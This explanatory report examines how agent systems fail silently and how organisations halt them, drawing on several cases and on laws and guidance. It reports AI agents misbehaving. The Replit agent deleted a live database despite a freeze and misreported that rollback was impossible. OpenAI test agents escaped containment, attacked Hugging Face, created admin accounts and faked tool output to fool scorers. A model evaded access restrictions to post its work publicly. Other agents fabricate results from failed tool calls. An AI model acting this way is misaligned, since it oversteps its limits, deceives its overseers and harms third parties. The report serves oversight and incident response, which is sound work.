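| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days | The payee check reads an old copy of the supplier list |
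| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | "Free quota used up" reached the owner as "502: Bad Gateway" | "Account closed" reaches staff as "payment error" |
| Chained fabrication | 4 | Error messages became a news analysis | A failed lookup becomes a note that the supplier is changing banks |
| Omitted steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule | Nobody switches on the nightly comparison with the bank's records |

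The 60-day silence belongs to the last class. Backups to an external disk were failing because the Mac's privacy controls denied background jobs access. The same controls blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the diagnosis recorded the empty result as normal. Wu and Claude tested and rejected six explanations before the operating system's log showed the denials.

Suppose the harness doesn't know whether a payment to a supplier went through, and it requests the bank's list of recent transfers with an expired key. If it treats the empty reply as "no transfer found", it may pay the supplier twice. The harness has to record a rejected request separately from a successful one that found no transfer.

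A person found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Unit tests found almost none, partly by definition, since anything they caught never became a silent incident. The reader was also the owner, who set aside half an hour a week to look at the output as a user would.

The invoice company could do something similar by checking 20 random payments a week against contracts and supplier statements. If a fault affects 20% of payments, the sample has a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of including at least one bad payment. If it affects 1%, the chance is only 18%, so sampling is good for finding widespread faults but would probably miss a single forged invoice.

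### How an error message became a news analysis

In the fabrication cases, the error did reach the owner, but as false information that looked like normal output. Wu calls this *fail-plausible*. It differs from an agent's claim that it held back after it had acted, because here the model may have no idea that anything went wrong. One case went as follows:

1. A nightly job used a language model to extract themes from about 290 notes. One text from the web contained a malformed character.
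2. The character caused an error while the job was writing its request to the model, so the request went out incomplete.
3. The receiving program rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The job's logging function wrote this message to standard output, the channel that programs normally use for results. The script that had called the function treated everything on that channel as extracted themes and saved it.
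5. A second model call received the saved text, with an instruction to find connections between the themes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", about a well-known site for sharing AI models.
6. The system sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest. No check raised an alarm.

The most important repair was a small change that redirected the log messages to the separate error channel, so they could no longer mix with results. Wu also added instructions against fabrication to the prompts, but regards these as the last layer of defence.

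At step 5 the model's input included the words "HTTP Error 400", but they were presented as data to interpret, and nothing marked them as coming from a failed call. A harness should therefore keep a call's status separate from its content, and never pass the text of a failed call to a later step as if the call had succeeded.

Alerts can pollute a model's input in the same way. In another incident, Wu's system saved an alert in the chat history as an ordinary assistant message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told the owner to give a scheduling program full access to the disk. The invoice harness should send its alert to Priya and keep it out of the agent's conversation.

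Controlled tests suggest that the problem isn't limited to Wu's system. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planted tool faults in 2,100 runs by four agents. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. Partial results led to fabrication most often, in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% for a plain refusal of permission. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

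*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found a similar contrast in 1,920 trials with six models. The agents recognised that something was wrong 91.3% of the time when a tool returned an error message, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none.

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared answers with tool outputs, recalculated totals and sent corrections to the agent. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Recalculation doesn't detect missing rows, though, because $32,000 is the correct total for half a table. To catch that error, the harness would also need to know how many rows to expect.

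### Alerts that don't depend on the part that failed

During the nine-hour outage, the gateway, the program that carried messages between Wu's assistant and its owner, was down. Three alarms should have reported it. A quiet-hours setting suppressed the first on both its channels, including the one for emergencies. The second, a program that checked whether the gateway was running, logged a warning but alerted nobody. The third, a restart script, reported success without checking that the gateway worked.

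Extra alarms help little if one cause can disable them all. Notifying a second person also helps little if both people are away on the same public holiday. If one quiet-hours setting silences three alarms for eight hours a night, all three fail in at least a third of outages that begin at random times.

Wu's rule is that an alert must not travel through the part whose failure it reports, so alerts about a dead gateway now take a different route. The invoice agent's alerts also need a separate route, even though the agent lacks credentials for the alert channel. If the harness sends alerts through the company's mail server and that server goes down, the agent may halt correctly without anyone being notified. A small program at another provider could check for a signal from the harness every five minutes and phone Priya if two are missing, so the call would not depend on the harness or the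 mail server.

An agent can also silence a channel by accident. The 13-hour silence began when Wu's agent finished a task and wrote notes to HEARTBEAT.md, a file that the software around the model reserved for instructions. Once the file had content, the model answered every message with a fixed phrase meaning that nothing needed attention, and the gateway removed that phrase from outgoing messages. The owner received no replies, although every component worked as designed. Wu has since blocked the agent from writing to the file.

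### Monitors that fail without anyone noticing

When the text tool stopped Wu's monitoring script, the script stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. The script now updates a file at regular intervals, and an independent job raises an alarm if the file gets too old.

Even a monitor that is running may check nothing. Wu's audit program read the code for each check from one field of a configuration file, but 67 of the system's 827 checks (about 8%) had their code in a field with a different name. For months the program ran empty code for each of these checks, found no error and recorded a pass. A separate bug hid checks that crashed. The summary counted only results marked "fail", so it left out checks that ended in "error" and the audit reported that all was well.

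An invoice harness could avoid the second bug by reporting how many checks passed, failed, crashed and never ran, and by raising an alert if the total differs from the expected number. This wouldn't reveal the empty checks, which would count as passes.

Language models used as monitors can also miss errors or report false ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that models judging whether an agent succeeded tend to take a confident closing message as evidence of success. In one of its two test collections, the rate of false success claims was 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44–52% where none could. In Wu's system, a model that reviews the previous day's output found real faults but also reported a truncation that didn't exist, because of how it sampled the text.

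### Testing a guard by causing the failure

Wu discovered the empty checks after adding a new check and deliberately breaking the rule it was supposed to enforce. The check still passed. Wu now tests every new guard by introducing a violation, confirming that the guard reacts, and then undoing the change.

Yuan and colleagues, who studied conventional software, suggest a related method of starting from an error handler and working backwards to a test that triggers it. Developers usually start a system, inject errors and see what happens, but this may never produce the rare sequence of events that leads to a particular handler. Yuan and colleagues calculate that simple tests of error-handling code would have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures they studied.

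To test the invoice agent, the tester would use a copy of the system with a simulated bank and submit an invoice whose account number doesn't match the supplier record. The test passes only if the harness refuses the payment, the agent and its child agents stop, Priya's phone rings, and the context snapshot opens. A second test should crash the payee check, because a hook that fails open would let the payment through.

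Overlapping guards need separate tests. If the payee check blocks every forged invoice, a later rule against paying recently changed accounts never runs, and no one would know if that rule did nothing. The tester has to switch off the first guard in a test copy of the system to see whether the second works.

A monitor based on a language model may miss an input it caught before, whereas a fixed rule will probably react to the same input again. Even if the monitor catches all 20 planted forgeries in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, so it needs many more trials, and new ones whenever the provider changes the model.

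### What audits catch

Wu checked whether the audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught that incident. It would have prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. With the checks Wu added afterwards, the audit now blocks, at least by half, 13 of the 15 incidents (87%) from recurring.

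The zero overstates the audit's weakness, because an incident entered the collection only if every automated indicator had stayed green. A problem that the audit caught early would not have been among the 15. The 87% is Wu's own assessment of Wu's repairs, and it covers repeats of known failures. Still, both figures are consistent with the results for AIR, the incident-response system whose rules nearly eliminated repeat incidents when its agents reran the same tasks.

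Whether a failure recurred depended partly on how Wu recorded the lesson. Two days after Wu fixed a missing line of code in one place, the same omission turned up in eight others, because an automated tool had copied the mistake. When Wu turned a lesson into an automatic scan of the whole codebase, the study recorded no recurrence of that failure, though some scans had been running for only a few weeks when it ended. New kinds of silent failure kept appearing at about the same rate.

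Each new safeguard can also fail in its own way. Wu built an audit program that compared the jobs the system was supposed to run with the jobs on its schedule and corrected any differences. A bug in the program added duplicate entries to the schedule three times before Wu restricted it to reporting differences. A nightly audit of the invoice agent should likewise have keys that let it read the supplier records and the bank's list of transfers, but not change records or send payments.

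## Case reports: stops and alerts that came late, and a stop that caused the loss

Five cases from 1996 to 2026 are documented in enough detail to examine what signal existed, who saw it, what was halted and when, and what record survived. Three involve AI agents, and two involve conventional software that acted faster than people could.

One well-documented case can refute a general rule. If a halt destroys a rocket, halting is not always safe. A case can also prove that a chain of events is possible, but not how often it occurs. It is weak evidence that another policy would have led to a better outcome, because nobody can rerun the event. Failed policies are also overrepresented, because inquiries mostly follow disasters and nobody publishes a report when a halt blocks a bad payment in time.

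### Ariane 5: a halt that worked as specified

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its ignition sequence began and then broke up. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), traced the loss to two computers that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup, with identical hardware and software.

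The specification required these computers to respond to any exception, an error that interrupts a program, by reporting the failure to the rest of the rocket, storing its context in permanent memory, and shutting down. This is close to the fail-stop design, and it includes the same notification, snapshot and halt as a policy for agents.

The exception occurred when the software converted a number to a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The number depended on horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4, the older rocket that used practically the same software. The backup computer hit the error first and shut down. About 0.05 seconds later the active computer did the same, leaving the rocket without guidance. Neither computer could restart, because recalculating the rocket's orientation in flight is too difficult.

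Lions and colleagues concluded that the error alone would not have destroyed the rocket and that the decision to shut down the processor was fatal. The failed calculation was needed only to align the instruments before launch, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement left over from Ariane 4. On the invoice agent's four-level scale, this failure would have been negligible, but the rule treated every exception as critical.

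The halting threshold, (*H* + *S*)/(*eD*), leads to the same conclusion. The damage *D* from ignoring the failed calculation was close to zero and the harm *S* from halting was the loss of the rocket, so no probability of damage could have justified the shutdown.

The rule made sense for random hardware faults, which were the failures its designers had in mind. If each computer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking during a flight, and the two break independently, both will break in only one flight in a million. Halting a broken computer then does little harm because the other takes over. But a design error in shared software affects both at once, as it would with Schneider's duplicated processors, and on this flight the rule shut down two computers whose hardware was working.

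The failure report also did harm. After the active computer failed, it sent a diagnostic pattern over the connection that normally carried flight data. The main computer treated the pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Wu's assistant similarly turned an error message into a news analysis because the error arrived on the channel meant for results.

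Investigators had to search the wreckage for part of the stored context. The rocket transmitted failure details only for whichever computer failed first, which was the backup. The details for the active computer were in its own memory, in debris scattered over about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. Searchers found both computers, and the board used their memories to determine exactly what had failed. Lions and colleagues recommended transmitting more data after a failure so investigators would depend less on wreckage. An agent's context snapshot should likewise be sent to another machine.

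The board also recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, and that software confine an exception, where feasible, to the task that caused it. This advice suits a rocket, which has no safe state in flight. The invoice agent, however, can wait, and guessing a supplier's account number would be dangerous. Ariane 5 is therefore a counterexample to the rule that software should halt on every error, but not to halting where waiting is harmless.

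A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one with Ariane 5's planned trajectory. The project's full flight simulations used software models in place of the two computers. Engineers have also disagreed about the root cause. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) says the board blamed poor software engineering, and uses the board's own account of events to argue for different causes. A single case may not settle which weakness mattered most, even when everyone accepts the sequence of events.

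### Knight Capital: 97 emails and no way to stop

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program sent orders by mistake. The SEC order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the US securities regulator's findings. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

A technician installing new code had missed one of the eight servers that routed orders to the market. That server still held an old, unused function called Power Peg, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. When 212 customer orders arrived with this setting, the server kept sending orders to the market after those orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

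From about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. No specific person was expected to act on them, nobody had to acknowledge them, and the router didn't wait for a reply.

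When the market opened, senior staff did notice another signal, a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and didn't display the account's limit, so they had to know the limit to see that the firm had exceeded it. The account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where this one was coming from, so staff didn't know what to stop.

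The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion. If they had built up evenly in that account, they would have passed the limit in about one second. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, since it already had them for some strategies in one trading group, but the router had none.

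Knight also had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse because those servers then began to run the old function too.

This strongly supports halting before diagnosing. The repair depended on a correct diagnosis, and a wrong one made matters worse. Disconnecting the router required no diagnosis. A halt would have delayed genuine customer orders, but the loss averaged about $10 million each minute the router kept running.

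Knight's records let the SEC reconstruct the morning afterwards, but they had been of little help to the staff at the time. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation, or a procedure that brought the emails into Knight's monitoring, could have prevented the loss. The claim about the double-check is more convincing, because to act on the emails, someone would have had to work out within 89 minutes why the router was reporting an error about a function the firm had stopped using in 2003.

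Knight had an earlier chance to look for this kind of weakness in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate price quotes. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. The repair, like AIR's rules, guarded mainly against a repeat of the same failure.

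### Replit: a freeze that existed only as an instruction

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his public posts, he had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway. It then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

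The freeze was only text in the conversation, and the harness still carried out the destructive command. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after seeing empty query results. That explanation may be no more reliable than the agent's claim about the rollback. If it is right, the model received the only warning before the deletion, and no monitor halted the agent or alerted Lemkin.

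The conversation and a recoverable copy of the database survived, but Lemkin could still have lost his data if someone had believed the false claim about the rollback and started rebuilding the database by hand. After a failure, the harness should therefore query the backup system to find out what staff can restore, and include the result in the alert.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan without making changes. Both measures limit what the agent can do, however it interprets its instructions. There is less evidence for this case than for Ariane 5 or Knight Capital, mainly one customer's posts and the company's replies.

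### OpenAI and Hugging Face: three weeks of warnings

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident, and reviewers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 of them communicated over an improvised message board and that about 700 of those joined the attack.

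OpenAI's report gives the following sequence of signals and responses, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using message boards in June |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for services that accept connections | Responders traced it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that no stop was required |
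| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an overloaded server | OpenAI took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials; cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool detected unusual requests to the system that manages identities and permissions | Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
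| 20 July | Hugging Face recognised credentials that OpenAI had found in its investigation | OpenAI blocked the evaluation completely and cut network access |
| 23 July | – | Staff reported that all workloads using the main model's family had shut down |
| 25 July | – | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff found another checkpoint, a saved version of a model, from the same family | OpenAI shut it down |

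On 27 June, the tool raised an alert, and people investigating it discovered that agents in an evaluation were using a shared server as a message board. Detection and notification had worked, and the failure was the decision not to stop the evaluation at that point. A port sweep may have looked like normal behaviour in a test designed to measure hacking ability. But stopping would only have wasted some computing time and caused a delay, so by the cost rule even a small chance of a real break-in would have justified a halt.

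The restart on 7 July was also a mistake in hindsight. Responders had found evidence that somebody had gained administrator control of the server, and closed the routes they knew about, but agents had reached the internet again by 8 July. OpenAI reports that the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know about the message board or its significance at the time, although the 27 June responders had already identified it. Whoever decides on a restart therefore needs the earlier alerts about the same agents as well as the latest one.

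The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and its end was not due to detection by OpenAI. Many agent runs stopped together early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Agents were still active inside OpenAI's own systems six days later, so the drop in messages on 13 July was not proof that they had halted.

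The first stops came five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. Within three hours of the alert, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. At 16:48 they created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

Responders had to do more than end the runs, as in the halt sequence described earlier. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories used for messages. Other agents could have used these accounts and repositories after the original runs ended. On 19 July, agents based on another model had regained administrator access with material left behind by earlier agents.

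Staff reported that the family's workloads had been shut down, but a checkpoint was discovered six days later, on 29 July. An organisation can't reliably halt every copy of a model without a complete list of where the copies are running. A company that has given several departments their own invoice agents needs the same kind of list to halt them all reliably.

OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only after contacting the victim, Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. For the invoice company, the equivalent would be a supplier calling about a missing payment. That call needs to reach someone who can halt the agent, because an outsider may notice a failure before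 any monitor does.

### A large record with gaps

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating this incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the reviewers sometimes didn't catch for a while, and the reviewers could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

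The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some actions were missing because the agents' containers had been reset. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the reviewers had to estimate when each one happened. They would not have needed to if the harness had recorded the time of every event.

Agents had also altered part of the record. At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls with false recorded output. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested they wanted to fool the evaluation's automated scorer. But a reviewer who trusted such a transcript could be wrong about which command had run.

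OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This fits the reviewers' finding only if those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI supplied, or if OpenAI did not count these tests. The copy of the message board is also open to doubt, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the messages. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably did not change the messages materially, but they could not rule it out.

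The scope excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs, so the review can't confirm the times of OpenAI's alerts or the reasons for its decisions. The account of who saw what, and when, therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the reviewers state that they noted any redaction important to their conclusions.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a fuller inquiry should examine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned measures would address the causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

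### A pause unless staff can rule out danger

OpenAI has since begun extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and tool actions to training and evaluations, and eventually to every workload in which a model can use tools. It now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment.

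OpenAI now expects the people reviewing an alert to pause the activity if they can't conclusively identify the alert as false within 30 minutes. Someone must therefore establish that it is safe to continue, whereas on 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

For the alert of 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 13:03, even if the notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes. That was 100 minutes before agents read the stored secrets and more than four and a half hours before responders began stopping runs. The calculation assumes that the alert would have counted as severe and that staff could have stopped everything quickly.

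When OpenAI published its report, it was still developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. It was also developing a mechanism to end evaluations automatically if paged staff don't respond.

OpenAI also plans to define which behaviours require escalation at each level of severity, which teams must take part, and who has authority to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. It is adding tripwires to detect intruders and automated probes that test whether its controls still work, as Wu tests each new guard.

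According to OpenAI, its current reasoning monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is a test on an incident that was already known. A monitor can always do well on one past case if it is sensitive enough, and OpenAI's report gives no false-alarm rate. A team could probably investigate an occasional page within OpenAI's deadline, but frequent false alarms would bring back alert fatigue.

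### Pausing a model before restoring access

OpenAI had also paused access to a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, staff observed failures that the existing evaluations had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the case.

In one test, described by IT Brief New Zealand, the model found a way to speed up the training of a small language model. Its instructions were to report the result only in Slack, the company's messaging service. Instead, it spent about an hour looking for a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted the work on GitHub, following the benchmark's public instructions. Earlier models had failed to get around the restrictions and given up on that part of the task.

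The signal here was a public post. OpenAI could delete it but could not be sure that nobody had copied it. A monitor that checked each command separately might have missed the attempt until the post appeared, since testing a connection or reading a public page can be harmless. OpenAI concluded that monitoring also has to answer the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

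Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new evaluations, trained the model further, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control. OpenAI reports that improvements on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. No outside reviewer has confirmed this, and OpenAI made several changes at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

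OpenAI handled the restart cautiously and restored only limited access. A company could restart its invoice agent the same way after a critical failure. It could let the agent sort invoices for a few days, then let it make small payments to accounts that staff have already verified.

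## Laws, guidance and surveys: what organisations are asked to do and what they do

OpenAI set its own rules for pausing and restarting its models after the July incident. The European Union's AI Act will make some comparable rules compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to automatically record events that help people identify risky situations and monitor how the system is working. Both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act lists specific contents only for some biometric systems, so the provider of an agent that screens job applicants, which is also high-risk, could argue that a log of the agent's decisions is enough. Such a log might leave out the model's input, which Chen and colleagues found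 to be the most useful part of a trace for locating the faulty step.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interrupt it, where appropriate and proportionate, with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A person has to press the button, and the article doesn't require the software to halt itself after a critical failure. Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans, but only as one possible way to make a system robust. The screening agent could send hundreds of wrong rejections overnight, even with a working stop button, if nobody was awake to press it. Since Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, a regulator might not accept that arrangement.

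Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. But the article largely leaves deployers to decide how to alert their own staff.

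Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report can be incomplete.

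Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system while investigating if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A context snapshot and a saved copy of the exact version preserve evidence that a hurried repair could destroy. But the reporting deadlines do not help contain an incident in progress, such as the one in which Knight Capital lost $460 million in about 45 minutes.

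None of these duties applies yet. The first were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts.

The invoice agent falls outside them because paying suppliers is not a listed use. Most coding agents and email assistants fall outside for the same reason. The invoice agent's model and harness would be high-risk if the company used them to rank job applicants. The Act also excludes most testing before a system goes on the market, so these articles would probably not cover an incident like the one in July, which happened during a developer's internal evaluation.

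The UK has no equivalent reporting duty so far. The ITPro article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes a government plan to examine how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plan contained no timetable and no obligation on developers. Any duty might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack.

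### Pulling the plug: the British guidance

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's computer security adviser, has published advice that is more practical and doesn't depend on a list of high-risk uses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, in May 2026 the NCSC urged organisations to establish, before they deploy an agent, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

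The NCSC issued a second set of advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems had taken unsanctioned actions. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately if somebody detects or reports an incident. Because stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, it also recommends controls that rapidly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

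Cutting off the invoice agent's model would prevent new decisions but would not stop scripts that are already running. Cutting the network would keep those scripts from reaching the bank. The other steps of the halt sequence, such as cancelling queued payments, would still be necessary.

Several of the NCSC's other recommendations would make an agent easier to halt. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, with credentials that last for the shortest workable time. A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the outside service, can add the credentials to each request so that the agent never holds them. A script written by the invoice agent then can't copy the bank key, and the company can cut off payments by shutting down the proxy.

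The NCSC also advises telling the agent when to stop and ask for approval, and repeating critical instructions that the harness might drop when it compresses a long conversation. But it warns organisations not to rely on prompting alone. The Replit case shows why, since the freeze existed only as an instruction.

The NCSC recommends keeping the agent's transcripts for investigations, together with access logs, proxy records and network traffic, and making the logs unalterable where possible. Investigators can then check the records against each other. In the July incident, some transcripts contained false tool output, and a network log kept outside the agents' reach could show which connections the agents had really made.

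Organisations may also want to run agents only in office hours at first, and extend this to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. They should make it easy for outsiders to tell whose agent they are dealing with, for example by using network addresses that anyone can look up. A supplier whose website receives a flood of requests from the invoice agent would then know whom to call.

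This advice is voluntary, and so is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It suggests that organisations first consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or whether they could reduce or eliminate the task.

### Bills in the US Congress and an order in California

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US Congress on 23 July. The bill is aimed at the companies behind the largest models. The draft Lieu posted, dated 13 July, covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions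 every year.

These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures that match the severity and urgency of the risk, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version. These measures resemble the severity levels in a failure-handling policy, but they apply to a whole model.

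After determining that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its telemetry (the data recorded about its operation), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then verify this, for example by audit or inspection. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

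Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage. Loss of control is also covered, and the draft's broad definition includes a system that pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. An order could therefore come before any large loss.

The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that a repeat of the July incident therefore wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power. One could argue that red-teaming ends once agents break out, because the draft defines it as testing in a controlled environment. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so it would be unclear whether officials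 could use the power when they needed to act quickly.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed a separate AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced model sold in the US to have a kill switch held by its developer. On 16 September Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended mandate would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. The objection stopped only the fast-track attempt, and Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced an act of the same name in the House on 24 September.

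The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is more relevant to a company that runs agents. The bill directs NIST to publish standards, guidelines and best practices, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that these would cover how organisations track agents, verify who built them, monitor their actions and decide whether those actions fall within accepted uses.

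None of these bills had become law by early October 2026. WLRN considered early action unlikely because the House was due to break until after the November elections. The Frontier Act, which WLRN also describes, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

In an executive order, California Governor Gavin Newsom has asked experts for recommendations on topics including emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work. An opinion piece in Gulf News notes that the order isn't evidence that a reliable, universal shutdown mechanism already exists.

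### Shutting down a model and halting an agent

Most of these American proposals concern models, whereas a failure-handling policy halts a particular agent. Stopping a model does not necessarily stop the agent, or vice versa.

The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from 12 June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. An invoice agent that depended on one of these models would have stopped paying suppliers during that time, even though the agent itself had not failed.

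In *AI already too powerful*, Lieu cites the episode to argue for his bill. Officials had to improvise with a trade law that let them either do nothing or force a worldwide shutdown, and he wants graduated options ready before the next emergency.
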